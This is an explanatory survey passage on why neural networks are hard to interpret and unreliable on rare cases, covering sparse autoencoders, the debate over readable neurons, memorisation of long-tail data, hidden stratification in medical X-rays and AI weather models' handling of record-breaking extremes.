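If features share neurons, a reviewer has to separate them before interpreting them. The most common tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations (the neuron outputs) of the first. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes the standard version.

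1. Run the original network on a large collection of inputs and record the activations of one layer. Each input gives a list *a* of *d* numbers.
2. Turn *a* into a longer list *z* of *n* numbers, with negative values set to zero: *z* = max(0, *W*ₑ*a* + *b*ₑ).
3. Rebuild the activations from the longer list: *â* = *W*_d*z* + *b*_d.
4. Adjust the weights and constants in both formulas to lower the loss

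$$L = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i$$

5. For each entry of *z*, look at the inputs that make it largest and give the entry a name.

The first term of the loss measures how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. The second penalises the total activity in *z*, which pushes most entries to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. If training works as intended, each remaining entry represents one feature. For the stored pair (−0.5, 0.87) in the three-feature case, the ideal *z* would be (0, 1, 0), and a reviewer could see from it that *x*₂ was present.

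But the penalty can favour the wrong description. When *x*₁ and *x*₂ occur together, the stored pair is (0.5, 0.87). The correct description uses two active entries, with a total activity of 2. An autoencoder with a spare fourth entry could use it for the direction (0.5, 0.87) and describe the pair with that entry alone, at an activity of 1. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ often occur together, training will favour the merged entry, even though the original network stores them as separate features.

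Barez and colleagues list several other faults. Some entries are "dead" (never active), and others duplicate each other. A feature may split into several narrower ones. In absorption, a general entry fails to activate in some cases that a more specific entry covers. For example, an entry for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake" because an entry for snakes covers it. A reviewer who relied on the general entry would wrongly conclude that the network had not detected the first letter. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random starting point can also produce a different set of features, which makes it doubtful that either set is the one the network uses.

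Cirillo and colleagues also point out that the concept a researcher is looking for may not be among the entries. Someone who wants to find and suppress a model's bias against a certain group may search thousands of entries and find none for it. This is only weak evidence that the network lacks the bias, since it may still have the bias in a form that the autoencoder did not capture.

A more basic worry is that the method can find meaning where there is none. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare this to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Similarly, sparse autoencoders and several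 other methods can give plausible-looking explanations of networks that have learned nothing because their weights are still random.

This may be partly because the input data has its own structure, which even a random network passes on. An entry that responds neatly to legal vocabulary could reflect the text rather than what the network does with it. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty, and test it against explicit alternatives. For an autoencoder, the obvious comparison is a random network of the same shape.

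### The dispute over readable neurons

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argued that researchers mostly don't need to separate anything, because the neurons are readable as they are. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a start-up that studies the internals of AI models, and he helped produce the evidence he now rejects. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, meaning that the network stored the car feature in a combination of dog neurons and later neurons could recover it. When Cammarata looked again, he found no later neuron that reads the combination, and he knows of no second published example.

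He blames weak tools and faults in the architecture for the unreadable last layer of InceptionV1. When he retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, the share of neurons in that layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100 per cent.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, which is a more direct test of the hypothesis. If networks pack unrelated features together when they run out of neurons, neurons in the small versions should have responded to the strangest mixtures of features. Instead, they covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for many specific cars.

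Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains new uses next to its old ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would find the combination arbitrary.

His figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. They are percentages of neuron *poles* rather than whole neurons, because a neuron can output positive or negative values and each sign may have its own use. Roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4 per cent are not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of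 neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata cautions that these numbers vary with the depth of the layer, how weak an activation still counts, and what the analyst regards as "one thing", such as whether equivalent idioms in two languages are one job or two. When he considers only strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97 per cent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, but his samples are small. He doesn't think a single score is very important and says he kept one because early readers felt lost without it. He calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

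*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that other researchers were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and said it made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the field's progress. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

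Nanda's reaction fits his team's earlier change of direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that over the previous year the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where they could measure progress. More readable neurons would make reverse-engineering a whole network easier, but it is not clear that they would make it feasible.

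In the weeks after the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) added a good deal of evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion from Goodfire. They studied a later Qwen model that sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many groups of neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen groups, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given only that description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

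Random text is an easy comparison, since even a vague description such as "sport" would rule most of it out. A harder test was to simulate a neuron's activity token by token from its description, in the range where it fires strongly. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

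A low share of active neurons can still be a large number. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also has neurons that are active for every token, which they left alone. When these are counted, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under their rule, not 7.8 per cent. The group has announced a test of the 90 per cent figure but had not published one by the end of November.

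*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", but it would look polysemantic if judged only by what makes it fire. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

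Superposition may still occur elsewhere in the same models. Most language models are transformers, in which layers of neurons read from and add to the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that something like superposition compresses features in this stream, where space is scarce, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons, but a reviewer would still need a way to separate the features in the residual stream.

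The neurons of current language models look much more readable than researchers believed in 2023, though the 90 per cent figure rests on one company's preliminary audits and a flexible definition of a job. Hilton's 0.01 per cent does not directly contradict that figure, because he was estimating how much people understand of a model's workings, including how its neurons combine.

### From labels to an algorithm

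Correct labels for every neuron are not enough to determine what a network computes. In the earlier two-neuron network for |*x*₁ − *x*₂|, an analyst could correctly label the neurons "*x*₁ is larger" and "*x*₂ is larger". If the network subtracted the second neuron's output instead of adding it, the labels would still be correct, but the network would compute *x*₁ − *x*₂, which can be negative. An engineer who had only the labels could not detect this fault.

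Gaps in the labels also matter more when an answer depends on many neurons. Suppose people understand 97 per cent of a network's neurons and an answer depends on 100 of them. If the gaps fall at random, the chance that people understand all 100 is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Many answers would be the same without one or two of those neurons, but an unexplained error may come from the neurons that nobody understands.

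An analyst derives labels from a sample of text, so they may be wrong for text unlike the sample. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, compares the Goodfire findings with the original purpose of this research, which included explaining harmful behaviour and anticipating it before anyone encounters it in use. A label that fits ordinary text is weak evidence about what a neuron will do in situations outside the sample. The network's algorithm would be better evidence, because it specifies what the network does with any input.

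Researchers have recovered a complete algorithm from at least one small network. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150, so the answer is 37. They trained the network on about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised these pairs and only much later began to get the others right.

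The network had learned to add by rotation. It represents each number *a* as an angle *ωa* by means of the pair cos(*ωa*) and sin(*ωa*), where *ω* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number. It then multiplies and combines the pairs for *a* and *b* in a way that adds the angles:

$$\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b$$

A similar formula gives the sine. Finally, the network scores every possible answer *c* by

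$$\cos\omega(a+b-c) = \cos\omega(a+b)\cos\omega c + \sin\omega(a+b)\sin\omega c$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct remainder. The angles for 150 and 37 coincide because 113 steps make a whole number of full turns, so the network needs no separate step for the division.

With one value of *k*, the best wrong answer would score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, barely below the correct answer's score of 1. The network adds the scores from five values of *k*. The correct answer then scores 5, while any wrong answer that scores well on one value scores worse on others.

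Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the network's weights as well as its outputs. The weights that encode the input numbers consisted almost entirely of waves at a few frequencies, each corresponding to a value of *k*. The weights leading from the neurons to the answers matched the sines and cosines of the final formula, and most neurons could each be closely approximated using waves of a single frequency. Removing the key frequencies from the network's computation made its answers much worse, whereas removing the other frequencies slightly improved them, as one would expect if those were leftovers from memorising.

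A developer could have confirmed that this network's answers were right by testing all 12,769 pairs, without understanding its algorithm. Knowing the algorithm, however, let Nanda and colleagues track the key frequencies during training and see the rotation method forming well before the network's answers on unseen pairs improved.

The example is also unusually easy to interpret, because the task has an exact definition and the researchers could recognise the trigonometry once they saw it. Nobody has an exact definition of good conversation or sound diagnosis that would help researchers recognise the parts of an algorithm, and a language model has far too many possible inputs to list.

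Another approach is to train networks that are easier to analyse. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced nearly all of a language model's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, they could then cut the network down to a small circuit and trace how it worked. One task was to end a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. Part of the circuit detects the opening mark and registers whether it is single or double, and a later step copies that information to the end of the text.

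A network with few connections has few interactions to trace, which addresses a difficulty that labelling the parts leaves unsolved. However, such a network needs far more computing power than an equally capable ordinary one, and the experiments used small models. A readable replacement is also little help to a company that wants to know why its existing model made a mistake, because the replacement may have learned a different method and may not make the same mistake.

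## Why rare and unusual cases are predicted badly

Even a network that people could fully understand would make mistakes, many of them on rare cases, because training reduces the average error across examples and rare cases contribute little to that average.

### What the average leaves out

Suppose the training cases fall into groups, and group *g* makes up a share *p*_g of them. The loss is then

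$$L = \sum_g p_g\, L_g$$

where *L*_g is the average loss within the group. A group that makes up 1 per cent of the data therefore has a weight of 1 per cent in every adjustment that the training algorithm makes.

A model's overall accuracy can rise even as its predictions on rare inputs get worse. For example, if a test set has 990 common inputs, on which a model errs 1 per cent of the time, and 10 rare ones, on which it errs 60 per cent of the time, the expected number of errors is 9.9 + 6 = 15.9 and the accuracy is 98.4 per cent. A change that halves the error rate on common inputs but makes the model wrong on every rare one lowers the expected number of errors to 4.95 + 10 = 14.95 and raises the accuracy to 98.5 per cent.

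Measuring the error rate for the rare group separately would expose the problem, but ten cases give only a rough estimate. A model with a true error rate of 60 per cent could easily make from three to nine errors in ten cases.

If developers know which cases are rare, they can give those cases more weight in training. When rare cases make up 1% of the data, multiplying the loss on each by 99 makes the rare and common groups count equally. Another method, GroupDRO, trains the model to do as well as possible on whichever group it currently handles worst. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, points out that such methods usually assume that someone has already defined the groups. No weighting can help with a kind of case that is missing from the training data.

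### How a loss function treats an outlier

The choice of loss also matters. Suppose five training cases have identical inputs, and the correct outputs are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11. The model has to give the same prediction for all five.

| Prediction | Total squared error | Total absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 100 = 100 | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 10 = 10 |
| 3 | 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 64 = 80 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 8 = 16 |

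If four cases have the value 1 and a fifth has the value 11, the single prediction that minimises squared loss is 3, the mean, which is wrong for all five cases. The prediction that minimises absolute loss is 1, the median, which is right for four cases and wrong for the fifth. If the fifth value were 1,000, squared loss would move the prediction to 200.8, while absolute loss would leave it at 1.

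Which prediction is better depends on where the 11 came from. If a clerk typed an extra digit, 1 is the right answer. If the numbers are an insurer's costs per customer and the 11 is a genuine claim, the insurer needs to charge at least 3 to cover its costs, even though no customer costs 3. Neither prediction shows that an 11 is possible. To show that, a model would have to output a distribution, with a four-in-five chance of 1 and a one-in-five chance of 11.

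If the fifth case differs from the others in some input, a flexible model can instead output 1 for the four and 11 for the fifth, in effect memorising the fifth as an exception. This brings the loss to zero under either definition.

### Why accurate models memorise exceptions

Large networks often memorise their training data, fitting 95 to 100 per cent of the labels, including wrong ones, while getting far fewer test cases right. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that this memorisation is necessary for high accuracy when the data have a long tail of rare subgroups that together make up a substantial share of cases. Photographs of birds, for example, show many species from many angles, and some combinations may occur only once in the training data.

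Feldman defined the memorisation of a training case *i* as

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \text{ when } i \text{ is in the training data}] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \text{ when it is left out}]$$

where the probabilities come from the randomness of training. If networks label a certain photograph correctly 95 per cent of the time after training on it and 15 per cent of the time otherwise, its memorisation value is 0.8.

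His argument concerns cases that are the only examples of their kind in the training data. For example, 50,000 training cases might be drawn from a population that includes 1,000 subgroups with a frequency of 1 in 50,000 each and 37,000 subgroups with a frequency of 1 in 5 million each. On average, about 370 subgroups of each sort will appear exactly once. Memorising a case from a 1-in-50,000 subgroup is worthwhile, because the model will probably meet that subgroup again. Memorising a case from a 1-in-5-million subgroup brings a hundredth of the benefit. But a single example doesn't show how common its subgroup is, so a learning algorithm can only memorise the useful cases by memorising the nearly useless ones too. For the same reason, it may have to memorise some mislabelled cases.

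Feldman also calculated how much not memorising raises the error rate. In one example, there are 50,000 kinds of case, the *i*-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*, and the training data contain 50,000 cases. About 17 per cent of the training cases are the only one of their kind. An algorithm that fails to fit these cases has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is about 15 per cent if there are ten possible answers.

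The calculation assumes that nothing else in the data reveals the answer for a rare subgroup. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested whether real networks behave as the theory predicts by estimating memorisation for every image in several standard collections. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70 per cent of the training images, because retraining a network repeatedly without each image in turn would have taken millions of runs. Each image was therefore missing from the training data of about 600 networks, which they could compare with the other 1,400.

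About 32 per cent of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the same number of randomly chosen images. The memorised images were a mixture of unusual examples and plain errors, but as a group they contributed more to test accuracy than the randomly chosen images did.

The difference of 0.8 points is modest, but individual images provide stronger evidence. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image raised the accuracy on a particular test image by an estimated 15 percentage points or more. The pairs included 1,462 test images, about 3 per cent of the test set, and for 1,298 of these only one training image had an effect this large. In most pairs the two images looked alike.

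*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), counts the study's results as further support, but adds that memorisation can do harm when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, suggesting that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of rare features. In a related problem, language models often give false answers about facts that their training text rarely mentions.

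Theoretical work on memorisation complicates the case against opaque models. Feldman showed that limiting memorisation, for example by compressing a model or protecting the privacy of the people in its data, reduces accuracy, and that the loss can be greatest for less common subgroups. A model small enough for people to read also has little room for exceptions, so it would probably lose accuracy in the same way when the data contain many kinds of rare case.

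The exceptions that a large network memorises are hard to inspect. Feldman and Zhang tried retraining only the network's last layer to save computation, but this method failed completely to detect memorised images. They concluded that most of the memorising happens in the earlier layers. A reviewer therefore can't find the exceptions by inspecting the last layer alone and remove those that came from mislabelled images.

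### Hidden groups in medical images

Developers cannot reweight a group they don't know about, or test a model on it. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when one label covers several visibly different conditions. They call this problem hidden stratification and looked for it in three collections of X-rays.

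A radiologist sorted the hip fractures in an existing model's test set by location and appearance. The model detected 98.1 per cent of all 643 fractures, but only 91.1 per cent of the 81 in the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0 per cent of the 38 that were hard to see. It therefore missed hard-to-see fractures about five times as often as fractures in general.

The second collection, MURA, contains X-rays of limbs labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". The researchers trained a network on 13,942 cases and measured its AUC, the probability that the network scores a random abnormal case above a random normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.91 overall and 0.98 for patients with metal implants, but 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease.

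Rarity does not explain this gap, because joint disease was about four times as common as implants. Joint disease is subtle on an X-ray, whereas metal is easy to see. The training labels were also poor. A radiologist who rechecked them found that only 60 per cent of joint disease cases had been labelled abnormal. The researchers thought this failure unlikely to harm patients, since joint disease is seldom an urgent or unexpected finding.

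The third result, which worried them more, came from a widely used model that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in a set of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. The overall figure was still a respectable 0.87 because 80 per cent of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain. The model did worse on untreated patients, for whom the condition can be fatal, than on patients who had already been treated. It had used the drain as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the data without being part of the disease.

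The radiologist found this failure without knowing how the network worked, but only by noticing a pattern in its wrong answers. A readable model with "chest drain" among its inputs would have shown a large weight on that input before anyone checked its errors.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to automate the search by clustering the test images according to the network's internal values. For pneumothorax, 17 per cent of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84 per cent in the low-error cluster. That difference would have given an auditor a strong hint. The clusters hardly differed for the limb X-rays.

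The problem remains open. *Beyond Metadata* reports that the patient records needed to define the relevant groups are often incomplete or unavailable. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains why the alternatives also fall short. Methods that measure how far an image lies from the training data catch gross outliers but can miss subtle differences in how a machine took the image. Clustering also has trouble with these differences because training encourages a network to disregard them, so its internal values may not separate the affected images from the rest.

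### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A model can memorise the single training example of a rare subgroup, but an event more extreme than any in its data is harder because there is no example to memorise. Researchers have studied such events most thoroughly in weather forecasting, where predictions can soon be checked against the actual weather and compared with those of established numerical models. Numerical models compute the atmosphere's future from the equations of physics. AI weather models are neural networks that learn from decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, then use each prediction as the starting point for the next.

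Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a network could infer the behaviour of the strongest storms from weaker ones. They used ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, and FourCastNet, an AI model they could retrain many times because it needs relatively little computing power. Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centres, so they removed every snapshot from 1979–2015 in which sea-level air pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This removed about a quarter of the data, including all or nearly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5.

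For comparison, they made a training set of the same size by randomly removing snapshots that had no strong cyclones. They trained five networks on each set and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5.

The networks trained with strong storms did fairly well. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all their forecasts reached Category 5. The networks trained without strong storms all predicted that Lee would weaken at first, then kept its pressure above 980 hectopascals, which made it at most barely stronger than the strongest tropical storm in their training data. The pattern held across the 20 storms. Even when a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in the training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken towards intensities found in that data. Nothing in the output indicated that the forecast was unreliable.

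The usual scores did not reveal the problem either. The networks that could not forecast a Category 5 storm were about as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. An agency choosing between the networks by average accuracy would have had no reason to avoid the ones that failed on Category 5 storms.

The reduced training set still contained storms with very low pressure outside the tropics, but these get their energy differently from tropical cyclones and did not help the networks. Strong cyclones from another ocean did help, because networks whose training data left out strong storms only in the western Pacific still forecast that storms there would intensify. On 3 of the 13 Pacific test storms, these networks did about as well as networks trained on the full data.

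Sun and colleagues concluded that the networks failed mainly because their training data lacked comparable storms. A failure to learn the physics does not explain the poor forecasts. These forecasts did violate the balance between wind and pressure found near the centre of a real cyclone, but networks trained on all the data violated it about as badly and still forecast the storms well.

They expected newer AI models to share the limitation, though they tested only FourCastNet. A later experiment suggests that the limitation is not universal. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) describes StormGen, a network that takes the first hours of a storm over southeast Texas and generates many possible continuations. The team withheld the 96 most extreme storm periods from training, including Hurricane Harvey, and then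 gave the network the opening hours of each. For a typical withheld storm, 34 per cent of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its true duration and its true peak intensity.

StormGen had an easier task than FourCastNet in some ways. The researchers told it to produce an extreme storm, and it generates scenarios for testing flood defences rather than forecasts. Still, it shows that a network can produce events stronger than any in its training data.

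### Record-breaking weather and the choice of loss

Models can also be tested on unprecedented events that occur naturally, without removing storms on purpose. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a grid point on land broke that point's 1979–2017 record for the month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid point and time separately. They then compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

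The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES across all weather, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking weather at nearly every forecast range, most clearly at short ones. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang compares this to an "implicit ceiling" at the most extreme past values.

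If researchers judge forecasts only on days when a record fell, a forecaster who predicts a record every day will look excellent. HRES still performed better when Zhang and colleagues checked for this problem by also counting false alarms and, separately, by selecting cases based on the forecast instead of the outcome.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, objected to the comparison with HRES. Developers often use squared loss to train AI models that give a single forecast, and a model trained this way predicts the mean of the possible outcomes. If four of five equally likely futures bring a value of 1 and the fifth brings 11, the model will forecast 3, which is correct for its task. With absolute loss it would forecast 1. HRES simulates just one possible future, so it will sometimes produce an 11. On this view,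 the AI forecasts are mild at least partly because of the choice of loss.

Wessel and colleagues instead compared models that output a range of possible futures. They examined forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from two AI systems, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, and from the European Centre's physics-based ensemble of 50 simulations. Between 39 and 45 per cent of record temperatures, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, were higher than in any of the 50 simulations. For WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9 to 17 per cent. Three days ahead, its probabilities for a record were also 24 per cent better than the ensemble's on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if a record was set, 0 if not).

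A simple statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's share of missed records to between 9 and 16 per cent, but the ensemble still did worse than WeatherNext 2 on the Brier score. The ranking also depends somewhat on which data the forecasts are checked against. Two standard reconstructions of the weather of 2022 contain 622,799 and 795,818 heat records, and only 317,268 appear in both. Measured against ERA5, the physics ensemble predicted records better at some hours. Measured against 5,778 weather stations, the AI systems again did better, but by a smaller margin, with 50 to 52 per cent of station records exceeding all their forecasts, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics ensemble.

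*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) measured how much information the older, single-value forecasts contain once a statistical method has turned them into probabilities. GraphCast and Fuxi were the most informative in most settings, even for record-level thresholds. If a model predicts 38 degrees whenever the true temperature is 41, a forecaster who knows about this error can still use the prediction to issue a warning.

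These results are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues. A temperature that breaks the record for London in July is ordinary in Madrid, and an AI model trained on data from the whole world may have learned from Madrid. By contrast, Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the entire tropics. Wessel and colleagues say that AI models may still have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data, but that this does not currently make them worse than the physics ensemble at forecasting record heat. Their evidence covers one year and one variable.

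*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the storm's location better than the physics ensemble for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be compared. However, the peak winds it predicted were too weak, and the physics ensemble's were more accurate. The training data may be part of the cause, because ERA5 itself understates the strongest winds, and FGN's intensities stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on more detailed data.

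Machine learning models can predict a storm's location poorly when its path is unusual. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but worse for storms that turned abruptly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

The most direct remedy is to add extreme events to the training data. Sun and colleagues suggested using physics-based models to simulate stronger storms than any on record. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, found a way to make such storms from ordinary ones. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and used gradient descent to find small changes to the initial weather that would make it resemble Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. The altered storm followed a path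 similar to Sandy's, but its central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower.

Errors in physics-based weather models are easier to diagnose. Meteorologists know, for instance, that these models poorly represent the calm layers of air that form near the ground at night, so they can expect certain errors and look for the cause in a particular part of the model. To establish one weakness of FourCastNet, Sun and colleagues had to train 25 networks, each of which took about a week on four graphics processors. They could do this without understanding the network's mechanism only because they had guessed which training data to remove.

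### When the outlier is the discovery

A badly predicted case may be the most valuable one in the data to a scientist, because it can be a sign of a second mechanism. Ghiringhelli argues that physicists therefore treat even one such case with great care, while most machine learning methods are designed to neglect it.

Suppose the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11 are measurements on five similar materials, and the fifth behaves differently because of a second mechanism. Minimising absolute loss gives a prediction of 1, which fits the first mechanism and ignores the second. Minimising squared loss gives 3, a value that neither mechanism produces. A large network might memorise the fifth material and fit all five perfectly, leaving no error to investigate, whereas a simple formula would leave a visible misfit.

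*Coherent collections of rules describing exceptional materials* (Foppa and Scheffler, 2025) argues that useful materials are often statistical exceptions, so a model that describes most materials well can overlook them.

Ghiringhelli's proposal is to look for a model's domain of applicability, the region in which it is accurate. He had worked on a method for this with Sutton, Boley and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying domains of applicability of machine learning models for materials science*. It treats the model as a black box:

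1. Run the finished model on test cases and record the error on each.
2. Describe every test case by a few properties that people understand, such as the percentage of aluminium or the angles of the crystal. These need not be the model's own inputs.
3. Search for a combination of simple conditions ("angle below 95 degrees and less than 40 per cent aluminium", say) that gives the highest value of

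$$\text{impact} = \frac{s}{k} \times \left(\bar{e}_{\text{all}} - \bar{e}_{\text{selected}}\right)$$

where *s* of the *k* test cases meet the conditions, *ē*_all is the average error on all of them, and *ē*_selected is the average error on those that meet the conditions.

4. Check the result on test cases that the search did not use.

Multiplying a region's share of the cases by its reduction in error prevents the search from selecting a tiny region where the model happened to do well. If the average error is 10, a region with 60 per cent of the cases and an error of 6 scores 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, while a region with 10 per cent of the cases and an error of 1 scores 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. Finding the best conditions is NP-hard, but in practice the search took much less time than training the model.

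Sutton and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data from the rule *y* = *x*₁³ − *x*₁ plus noise that grows with *x*₂. A linear model was accurate only for *x*₁ between −0.3 and 0.3, where the curve is almost straight. A model that relies on nearby training examples was accurate when the noise was low and *x*₁ was between −3.3 and 3.1, where there were enough examples. For a cubic polynomial, which has the same form as the true rule, the method set no limit on *x*₁ but excluded high and low values of *x*₂. The cubic model could predict well where examples were scarce because it had the right form, much as physical equations can for weather.

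They then applied the method to three leading models that predict the stability of transparent, electrically conducting oxides. All three had nearly the same average error, which was too high for choosing materials, but each had its own domain, the kinds of crystal for which it was accurate. Overall, 12.8 per cent of the best model's errors were too large for choosing materials, compared with 1.7 per cent inside its domain. A chemist could therefore use that model within its domain, even though its average error was too high.

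Knowing a model's limits is useful even when developers can retrain it, because a model adapted to one new domain may still fail in others, as *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) notes. These limits can depend on many properties. *Artificial intelligence-guided design of high-entropy materials from bulk to nanoscale*, a review of complex alloys and related materials, warns against defining the domain by chemical composition alone, since processing and grain size also matter. A model trained on slowly cooled alloys may be wrong about a rapidly cooled one made of the same elements.

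The search can only use properties that somebody has recorded, and it can only assess regions that contain test cases. It could have shown that the pneumothorax model was reliable for patients with a chest drain, but only after a radiologist had marked the drains on the X-rays.

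## Why models are confident where they are wrong

A bad prediction does less harm if it comes with a warning, but the forecasts that Hurricane Lee would weaken came with none, and neither do many other errors on unusual cases. Most classifiers report a confidence, the probability a model assigns to its own answer, which often stays high even when an input resembles nothing in the training data. *Knowledge-guided Machine Learning* warns that black-box models applied to unfamiliar scientific data can be highly overconfident in nonsensical results.

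### Confidence far from the data

A neural network that chooses between classes computes a score *f* for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_r e^{f_r}}$$

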